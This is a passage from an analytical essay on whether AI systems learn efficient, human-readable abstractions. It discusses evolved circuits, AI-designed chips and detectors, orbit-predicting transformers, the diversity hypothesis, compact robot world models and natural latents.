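One of the larger gains came from a higher level, where AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google DeepMind considers it an advantage that people can read and debug the rule. The company measured the gain itself, though it has good reason to track its computing costs carefully.

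Later projects apply the method to other kinds of low-level code. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) uses it to write kernels for graphics processors, scoring each candidate on whether it compiles, whether its answers are correct and how much faster it runs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that runs on Google's AI chips and computes on encrypted data without decrypting it.

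In all this work the program's purpose stays the same while its low-level code changes, much as premise 3 predicts. But the rule also implies that low-level work will become more common as it takes less effort. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Kernels that did not justify weeks of an expert's time may now be worth optimising.

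### What a coarse screen misses

Tuning code is an easy case for premise 3 because the system can run every candidate on a real processor. Most design problems are harder. A coarse model is usually accurate for the situations people built it for, or for those common in its training data. But an optimiser searches for the best option, which is often unusual, so the model may be inaccurate there. The learned weather models had a milder version of this problem, with errors that grew as the weather moved further beyond past records.

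Screening with a coarse model can promote a poor design or discard a good one. The detailed simulation will expose the first mistake but not the second, because discarded designs are never simulated in detail.

How much this matters depends on how closely the coarse score tracks true merit. Suppose both follow bell curves across the million designs in the earlier example. The best design is then typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. The table gives approximate results for different correlations between score and merit and numbers of finalists simulated in detail.

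| Correlation | Finalists | Total cost (units) | Best finalist, in standard deviations | Better designs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 million | 4.7 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 million | 3.6 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 11 million | 4.5 | about 3 |

The engineer loses almost nothing by screening candidates with a good coarse model. If the model is mediocre, ten finalists are too few, but simulating a thousand recovers most of the loss with about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate every candidate. More finalists can therefore mostly make up for a screen that is merely inaccurate.

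They cannot solve it if the best designs rely on something the coarse model leaves out. The score then doesn't help find those designs, and the engineer might have to simulate a large share of the million to find one. Three cases from hardware design suggest how often this happens and whether people can understand the results.

### A circuit that used more than logic

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, had a computer evolve a circuit on a real chip and presented the result at a conference in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The chip was made up of small cells, and software could set each cell to perform a simple logical function and connect to its neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits specified their settings, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or roughly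 10⁵⁴², possible configurations.

The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers normally do this with a clock or another timekeeping component, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

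He started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the output. It then bred a new set of 50 from the better performers, with an average of two or three random changes per string, and kept the best string unchanged. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which had gone by about generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

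Digital design treats each voltage as a 0 or a 1, a coarse-graining of a continuous quantity. This works because engineers follow rules that keep the voltages close to the two extremes and avoid many of the possible ways of connecting cells. These rules did not constrain evolution, and the evolved circuit used its cells as analogue amplifiers in feedback loops. Some of the output waveforms produced during its evolution would have seemed absurd to a digital designer.

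To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced every wire and found that only about half the cells had any path to the output. He then fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. Several cells with no wired path to the output were still necessary. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. In a digital model of the chip, those cells would have been irrelevant.

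The scoring method provides even more direct evidence for the objection. In earlier experiments that failed, Thompson scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. The successful experiment measured the average voltage, so a circuit that responded slightly differently to the two tones got a slightly better score. Evolution needed to build on these small differences, which the digital score did not record.

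Because the configuration relied on low-level physics, it worked less well in another part of the chip, where the cells are nominally identical, and its behaviour depended on temperature. Digital engineers give up some performance to avoid these problems. A design that relies only on the 0s and 1s will work on any chip of the same type, so someone who wants a million copies may well prefer it.

### Wireless chips

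Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reported a more practical case at the end of 2024. They designed chips for very high-frequency radio signals, the kind future wireless networks may use. At these frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines how signals travel through it. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

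Sengupta's group instead used a computer to choose which small squares of the chip's surface should hold metal. A grid of 20 by 20 squares has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible patterns. Solving the equations of electromagnetism for each candidate pattern would be far too slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would behave and used it to guide the search. The method produces designs in minutes. The researchers built chips from some of these designs, including broadband amplifiers, and measured their performance.

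The patterns can work better than conventional designs, but they look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. He also warned that the system sometimes produces arrangements that fail, so human designers still have to check and correct them.

"Coil" and "line" are high-level abstractions that make the design problem small enough for a person to solve, and dropping them made better designs possible. The search still worked at the level of metal shapes and electromagnetic fields, and did not need to model individual atoms in the squares.

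### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and measuring tiny changes in the arms' lengths. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better detector layouts.

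Ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can form more than 100 million layouts. Krenn and colleagues started from a grid full of components, each with adjustable properties, so that they didn't have to try the layouts one at a time. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a search that only adjusts numbers can also change the layout. The smallest grid they describe, with nine beam splitters, has up to 187 numbers to adjust. A program called Urania ran a thousand searches in parallel, used a detailed simulator to score the candidates, and took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

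It found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, even after the researchers had retuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each purpose. The improvement therefore had to come from the layout. For waves from the aftermath of a collision between two neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can detect collisions 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times (4.1³) as much space, so it would observe about 69 times as many collisions.

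Krenn and colleagues could explain several of the best designs. They had software remove every component that made little difference, simplified what remained by hand, and looked for known mechanisms. Most of the designs they examined send light into the arms from the side, and one uses two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. In a design for observing supernovae, light pushes on mirrors weighing only 10 grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold. The researchers recognised this as a new version of a known effect. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three they explained in detail, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity.

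According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the techniques in the designs are still completely alien to the researchers. But every design consists of lasers, mirrors and other parts that any optical physicist would recognise, so only the arrangement is alien. In the terms used at the start of the argument, this is much closer to divergence than to replacement.

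The search also found designs that scored well because of gaps in its model. The simulator calculated sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies across the range of interest. When the simulator used fewer, Urania produced what Krenn and colleagues call pathological solutions, which were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and poor in between. The main search also left out noise from random heat vibrations in the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers checked the simplified designs, they found unacceptable levels of this noise in those with very short cavities between mirrors, so they lengthened the cavities and optimised the designs again.

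Nobody has built one of these detectors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists effects that the scoring still omits, such as heat vibrations in the mirrors' suspensions and errors in keeping the beams aligned. It says that including them might change which layouts are best. Some components would also need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1 per cent.

### Correcting the coarse model during the search

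If an optimiser will find the errors in a coarse model, one remedy is to let it find them and then retrain the model. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) did this for the detector problem in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*. This problem is a hard test of a learned surrogate because changing a single setting can alter a detector's predicted properties by up to ten orders of magnitude.

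They first trained a neural network on a million random designs, fewer than 5 per cent of which respected the limits of real hardware. Then, in each of five rounds, they used the network to search for better designs, checked a million of those with the slow simulator, and added the results to the training data. The added data therefore contained the true properties of designs that the network had rated highly. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity.

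| Beam splitters | Settings | Simulator alone | With the surrogate | Simulator runs, alone | Simulator runs, with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 5.5 million | 2.2 million |
| 4 | 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 9.6 million | 2.2 million |
| 9 | 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 25.6 million | 2.2 million |

The surrogate is little faster than the existing simulator on the smallest problem but more than nine times faster on the largest. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the surrogate also used graphics processors, which the existing simulator cannot use. Even the network trained only on random designs found valid designs far more sensitive than any it had seen, so a coarse model can sometimes be useful outside its training data.

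Retraining mainly corrects the scores of designs that the network overrates. If the network wrongly gives a whole family of designs a low score, the search tends to avoid them, so the simulator doesn't test them and the error remains. Search programs reduce this risk by keeping some candidates that do not look best. Urania sometimes continues from a weaker design, and Kernel-Smith draws on both its fastest kernels and a varied selection of others. Neither method would have found Thompson's circuit in a digital simulation, because such a simulation cannot represent the effects the circuit used.

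### Do the goal and the plan stay high-level?

A defender of premise 3 can accept all of this and reply that low-level or unfamiliar physics changed only how each device met its goal, not the goal itself. Thompson's circuit still had to distinguish two tones, the Princeton chips still had to amplify radio signals, and the detectors still had to detect gravitational waves. Ruthenis's example of eye surgery rests on the same distinction between a goal and the means of meeting it.

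The reply is largely right about plans. An astronomer deciding what to observe with a new detector needs to know its sensitivity at each frequency, but not the position of every mirror. A low-level discovery can change the plan, and one that let a detector detect 69 times as many collisions surely would. Even then, the plan can usually account for the discovery with a few high-level facts.

But in each of these cases, people kept the goal in place. Thompson chose the tones and the scoring method, and Krenn and colleagues chose the frequencies. The search programs had no wider world model to return to and no plans of their own. These cases are good evidence that low-level work can stay within limits set from outside, but only weak evidence that a capable AI would set such limits for itself.

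Moving between levels also requires translating the goal, as Ruthenis acknowledges, and Urania's pathological designs show how the translation can fail. The researchers wanted a detector that was sensitive across a range of frequencies, but the program optimised for a list of particular frequencies. When the list was too short, the program produced designs that did well at those frequencies but not across the range. People who understood the original goal noticed the error and lengthened the list. The diamond problem is a more extreme version of the same difficulty.

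The high-level description of a finished component can also leave out something important. "Tone detector" is an accurate name for Thompson's circuit on one part of one chip at ordinary temperatures. A plan that relied only on that name might fail on a hot day, and the planner couldn't work out why from the plan. Engineers can guard against this without fully understanding how the component works, by testing it under many conditions or by building a system around it that detects failures and resets it.

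Whether a system uses low-level detail in only a few places depends partly on how much computation that detail requires. If the detailed simulation in the screening example took 10 units of computation instead of 10,000, simulating all million designs would take 10 million units, and an engineer might well skip the coarse screen. The engineer would still describe the goal in ordinary terms, such as an amplifier that works over a certain range of frequencies. Someone inspecting a capable AI's plans might likewise find goals and components with familiar names, even if many of the components worked in ways that nobody could explain.

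## Whether training produces efficient abstractions

Engineers screen designs with a coarse model because computation takes time and money. Premise 4 is that training also leads neural networks to efficient models, but training usually doesn't penalize a network for the computation it uses.

### A limit instead of a price

A neural network turns an input into an output through many additions and multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by, its weights, start out random. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A network of a given design performs about the same number of operations for each output whether its weights encode a simple rule or many special cases. Replacing the special cases with the rule saves no computation, so training does not directly favor the change.

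In the formula for the flock of birds, this means giving computation a weight of zero. Training does impose limits, however, on how many weights a network has to store what it learns and how many layers of processing it can use before it must produce an output.

A limit on operations has different effects from a penalty for each operation. Suppose training found the most accurate model that fit within the limit. If the network could perform two million operations per step, training would find the model of every bird, which takes a million operations and is only 0.4 metres more accurate than the 15-number summary. If the limit were 1,000 operations, training would find the summary. At the higher of the two penalties in the earlier table, the summary would be the better choice in both cases.

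Limits on computation are enough to rule out replacing high-level concepts with models of individual atoms. Simulating the flight of a thrown ball atom by atom takes about 2 × 10⁴⁰ updates, so a network that performs a trillion operations per answer can't be doing it. But these limits don't make a neat high-level concept more likely than a collection of narrow rules if both fit within them.

The learning method also has biases. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks greedily learn the simplest features first and never revisit them. This favours compact models, but the simplest feature may match the right answer only by coincidence. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to identify cows by the colour green, which is a simpler feature than a cow's shape.

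### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a good test because it has two accurate descriptions at different levels. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about gravitational force. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

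The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how well predictions match the truth:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A score of 0.9999 means the squared errors add up to a ten-thousandth of the total variation, so a typical error is about 1 per cent of a typical value's distance from the average.

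Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe to find out what these predictions were based on. A system's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when its data don't determine the answer. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples. In each set, the correct output was a simple invented function of a planet's true state, which in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained a copy of the network on each set and looked at its outputs for new inputs.

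If the network had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, the copies would give similar outputs for planets in similar states and different outputs for planets in different ones. A comparison model that received the true state directly did this, but the copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The researchers also retrained the network to output the gravitational force itself. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and the network's forces at the other points were poor. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's outputs. Newton's law is

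*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out the distance altogether. For the comparison model, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

A search like this always returns some formula, so the cosines probably mean only that no simple law fitted the outputs. The force depends on the planet's own mass, and an orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the larger test's training data. Within one system only the distance changes, so two values should have been enough for a network that had learned the inverse-square law.

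The researchers gave a smaller version of the test to three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a list of 450 positions with 10 forces filled in, and no hint of what the numbers measured. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training data included plenty of text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

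### Just enough of the board

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn enough about the board to identify legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, and their top choice for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained one network to reproduce the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

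The inductive bias probe gave a similar result. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. The networks seem to recover little more of the board than they need to work out which moves are legal.

This is a kind of coarse-graining, but the summary isn't closed, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. A model that carried only the summary forward would fail, but a transformer goes back to the whole list of moves at every turn, so its training doesn't require a closed summary. A network can therefore be accurate without closure, which is much of what makes a concept such as "traffic jam" reusable.

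The difference matters when the task changes. Vafa and colleagues retrained the networks to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that did better on the probe generally did better on these questions too.

### How the input changes what a network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the force was missing and found that much depended on how the network received its data. They changed three things.

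The first was the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn which intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best simple readout of a coordinate from its symbol's internal code had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, so a network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate it accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

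This let small errors build up when the network predicted a long path, because each predicted position became part of the input for the next. The simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than symbols at every training set size they tried.

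Even then the network did not learn Newton's force until the researchers shortened its history to two positions. Two are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM***r**(*t*) / |**r**(*t*)|³)Δ*t*²

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. In the study's units *GM* is 1 and the time step is 0.2. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would bring it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 to (0.9799, 0.1987), and its true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

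Liu and colleagues then checked how well a linear formula could calculate the force, or the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A typical error is about 32 per cent of the typical spread at 0.9, but only about 3 per cent at 0.999. So with two positions, the network's activity contained an accurate force and a rough ellipse. With 100 positions, the ellipse was accurate and the force was rough.

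The networks with longer histories also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse's robustness to noise. If each recorded coordinate is off by 0.01, the straight-line step in the formula above is typically off by about 0.022, more than half the size of the gravitational pull the network has to add. An ellipse fitted to 100 points averages out much of that noise.

### What the orbit studies mean for premise 4

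The ellipse is the higher-level description, since a few numbers summarise the whole path without referring to forces. A network that had the history learned this description, as we would expect from the argument about the neighbour. It did so because the ellipse gave better predictions, and saving computation had little to do with it. The training measured only accuracy, and a transformer that takes in 100 positions does more computation than one that takes in two.

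Which description is better also depends on what else the network has to predict. A comet moving fast enough to escape the sun follows a hyperbola, so a model limited to ellipses will get its path wrong, while the force law still holds. Liu and colleagues expect the force law to generalise much further than the ellipse for this kind of reason, but they call this speculation and didn't test it.

Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extrapolates after retraining, while Liu and colleagues tested what can be read from its activity. A quantity may be readable without affecting the network's predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even small networks trained to reproduce logic gates fit many different explanations of what they compute. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler task, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass,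 so two positions would not have been enough to determine the pull of gravity.

Neither study's network resembles a general-purpose AI, which has to predict many things besides ellipses. If a network learns only what its task requires, a more varied task might require better concepts.

### The diversity hypothesis

The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* proposed such a link after examining a network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game. The player runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin, and the game generates a new layout for every level. According to *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, only the third of the network's seven main layers contained features people could recognise, such as detectors for coins, enemies and saws. The earliest layers even lacked the edge detectors that networks trained on photographs reliably learn.

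The third layer detected objects, and the game varied their positions. But all saws looked the same and the rules never changed, so the network could recognise saws by a crude trick and learn tricks for the rules too. The article therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: recognisable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level.

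Ruthenis extends this to whole sets of rules. A network that plays a thousand different games could store separate tricks for each one, but eventually the tricks take up too much memory, and a general method for working out any game is more compact. The limit on the network's size does create pressure towards abstraction in this case, but only because the task is so varied.

The hypothesis came from one network and one game. Two later studies are much better tests because they deliberately varied the diversity of the training data, but they measured abstract structure inside the network rather than whether people could recognise it.

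### Testing diversity with word patterns

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to continue simple patterns of arbitrary symbols. To illustrate with words, "cup tree cup" has the pattern ABA, and "cup tree tree" has ABB. Given one example and two new words, such as "dog lamp", the network had to supply the third, which is "dog" for ABA and "lamp" for ABB.

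The more words are available, the less a model can rely on memorising. A training set of two million questions covers 18 per cent of the about 11 million questions possible with 50 words, but only one in ten billion of the about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible with 10,000 words.

Li and Webb tested whether a network had an internal code for the pattern, independent of the words. They averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA examples, did the same for ABB, and calculated the difference. They then added this difference to the network's activity as it processed a new ABA question. If the network relied on a general code for the pattern, its answer would switch to the one for ABB. Their "flip rate" is the share of answers that switched.

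| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 100 words | 5% | 500 or more words | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (100 words) | 2 patterns | 5% | 10 patterns | 95% |
| Number of training examples | 200 examples | near 0% | 100,000 examples | 100% |
| Words tied to one position in the pattern | all words | near 0% | no words | 98% |

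With 200 examples, the network failed on new questions. The 100-word network is more revealing because it used some statistical shortcut to answer new questions accurately, while having almost no general code for the pattern.

The last row of the table shows whether networks relied on a particular shortcut. During training, some words appeared only in the A position and others only in the B position, so a network could answer from the words alone. When the researchers swapped the positions, networks with a 100-word vocabulary and fully biased training failed, while networks with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

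With small vocabularies, the networks did not always keep the shortcut. Li and Webb continued training long after the networks had become accurate, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Training can therefore replace a collection of shortcuts with a general rule even when accuracy has almost no room to improve. The study doesn't establish what causes this change, and nobody knows whether it also happens in large models with mixed training data.

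The design of the network mattered less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with abstract rules, and then replaced it with a much plainer network, which reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs but needed about twice as many training steps. This fits with the orbit studies better than it may seem, because two of Liu and colleagues' three changes altered what information the network received and how precisely.

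A second task gave similar results. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall". Tying words to one role reduced the flip rate from 100 to 44 per cent. But both tasks are tiny, and the networks developed only part of the mechanism that researchers have found in large language models for the same kind of pattern.

### Testing diversity with pictures

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) asked when a network learns properties such as colour and shape as separate concepts. They trained image networks to name two properties of each picture, showed them only some of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. For example, a network might see red squares and blue circles in training and then be tested on a red circle.

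The results depended on the share of combinations in the training data:

- Below about 10 per cent, the networks learned misleading features and did no better than chance on new combinations.
- Between 25 and 75 per cent, the network's activity contained both properties, and its accuracy on new combinations reached 60 to 80 per cent.
- Above 75 per cent, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets, and the properties had separated cleanly. The internal code for a red square was close to a code for "red" plus a code for "square".

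Uselis and colleagues proved that once this additive structure exists, two combinations for each colour and shape are enough, under idealised conditions, to handle all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But the networks in their experiments needed to see more than 75 out of 100 to develop the structure.

They also report that more pictures of the same kind helped little. After a fourfold increase, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. The design of the test helps explain this, because each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object was a square, for example, no number of red squares could show which property was colour and which was shape.

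Large pretrained models only partly had the additive structure. CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models, each identified some properties in new combinations more than 90 per cent of the time but did much worse on others. Uselis and colleagues point out that even a collection of 400 million captioned images contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

### World models that leave out detail by design

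Developers can choose what a network must predict, so that it doesn't have to model useless detail. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It planned with a learned world model that had to predict the reward, how good a position was and which moves looked promising, but did not have to reproduce the board.

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues described the idea behind such models as the value equivalence principle. Two models of a situation are value equivalent if they agree on

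E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

for every way of acting and every measure of value that matters to the agent. Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *v* is the value of a state and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A model can omit the clouds drifting behind a video game, for example, if they never affect the score.

A value-equivalent model can also be quite unlike the world. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A model that predicts a single state worth 5 gives the right average, even if no such state exists. But if the agent also needs to know its chance of ending up with nothing, the model gives 0 per cent instead of 50. Grimm and colleagues showed that fewer models remain equivalent as an agent has to evaluate more ways of acting and more measures of value, until only the true model is left. Variety in what the agent has to evaluate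 therefore has the same effect as variety in the training data did in the experiments.

Robotics gives the best evidence on how much computation this approach can save. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that watches video and learns to predict a compressed internal description of what comes next, not the images themselves. To plan, a version for robots compresses a picture of the goal in the same way. It tries out many movements in its world model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. After the first movement, it looks again and makes a new plan.

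The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video, on the same graphics processor. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many options. Cosmos therefore took about 0.3 seconds per option and V-JEPA 2 about 0.002, a 150-fold difference. V-JEPA 2 was also more successful on most tasks. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, while Cosmos never did. The two models did equally well at grasping a box, succeeding in 20 per cent of trials.

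This comparison doesn't isolate the value of leaving out detail. Cosmos also works in a compressed space, though one that keeps enough detail to rebuild the video. It is also a much larger model, and according to the researchers, nobody had reported using it to control a robot before. Each task had only ten trials.

Later systems plan even faster. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Both work in a compressed space, but DINO-WM uses about 200 times as many units to describe each image. The two perform about equally well across a range of simple simulated tasks. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) succeeds more often and cuts planning time from about 34 seconds to 16 by predicting the result of a series of movements directly instead of step by step.

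Because these models learn to predict summaries that they produce themselves, they can get a perfect score by giving every image the same summary. This is the useless summary that Wolpert and colleagues warned about. Maes and colleagues avoid it by adding a second term to the training error that forces the summaries of different images to spread out. So even when the aim is a compact world model, training for predictability alone is not enough to produce a useful one.

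Developers do limit computation in such systems, but they do it when they choose a design, because a robot that takes four minutes per movement is of little use. This commercial pressure will probably push many AI systems towards compact models whatever the training process does, but it doesn't push them towards models people can read. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that this approach produces no readable images, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the predictions are harder to inspect. Someone can watch a generated video of a robot dropping a cup, but would need another tool to find the same event in a list of numbers.

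### Clean concepts or narrow rules?

Training can produce efficient abstractions or narrow shortcuts, and high accuracy on the training task doesn't show which a network has learned. The experiments suggest that a network is most likely to learn an efficient abstraction when its data vary so much that narrow rules stop working, and when its inputs represent the relevant quantities well. Longer training may also help. Without these conditions, a network can predict almost perfectly using shortcuts that fail as soon as the task changes.

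Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Training produces compact models mainly when they are also the most accurate ones across everything the network has to predict, because it doesn't select for the model that needs the least computation.

In the neighbour's case, this still supports the argument fairly well. Text and video show people in an enormous range of situations, and training a system to predict what they do in all of them strongly favours learning a general concept of a person. The same data contain almost nothing about the positions of individual atoms, so they do little to favour learning an atomic model of her. A surrogate such as UMA does learn about atoms, but its training data consist of atomic structures.

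The more realistic worry is that a system might make some predictions using neither a physical model nor a clean concept. It might forecast the neighbour's evenings from thousands of associations between weekdays, weather and bicycle lights, and be right nearly every week but fail when something disrupts her routine, such as a broken leg. Such a system would be hard to interpret for a different reason from the one the reader gave in 2022, because its representations would not be at any consistent level, high or low.

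## Whether the efficient concepts are the ones people use

Learning to predict people in many situations probably gives an AI some general concept of a person. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that the efficient concepts are largely the ones people already have. The claim about interpretability depends on this premise.

### Why concepts might converge

The main case for premise 5 is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. He divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

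"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time or many steps along a chain of causes. A gear may contain 10²⁴ atoms, but the rest of the machine responds almost entirely to its angle. In Ruthenis's Solar System example, each point mass has seven numbers, for its mass, position and velocity. The Sun's seven numbers help to predict the paths of Earth, comets and space probes. Predicting how warm Earth is would also require the Sun's brightness, but still not the position of any atom in the Sun.

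This partly answers the earlier finding that the best summary depends on the question. If noise destroys most of the detail before a system's effects reach distant observers, those observers have much the same information to work with, whatever they ask. This applies less up close, where a mechanic looking for a crack in the gear needs detail that never reaches the rest of the machine.

The hypothesis also has a weaker form, in which there are a limited number of good ways to summarize the world and each mind uses some of them. An AI might then lack some human concepts and have others that people lack, but people could learn most of the new ones. Premise 5, that the concepts are "largely" the same, requires a version between the two forms.

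### Natural latents

A latent variable is something not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions that make such a variable a good candidate for a shared concept. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two sets of observations and Λ be the latent variable.

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂. This is the condition Ruthenis uses to connect the levels of a world model, with Λ in place of *H*.
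- Redundancy: either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after we learn *X*₁.

A natural latent meets both conditions, at least approximately. The new condition, redundancy, rules out variables that can be inferred from only one part of the evidence.

Suppose many people glance at the neighbour's window and each write down whether her light is on. Each note has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the errors are independent, and beforehand the light is equally likely to be on or off. The state of the light meets the mediation condition exactly, because it is the only reason the notes agree. But if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are single notes, it fails the redundancy condition, since one note leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the light. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are separate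 sets of 15 notes, the state of the light is very nearly a natural latent, because a majority vote in either set is wrong only about once in five million times.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any small chunk contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no further information about that of a distant one.

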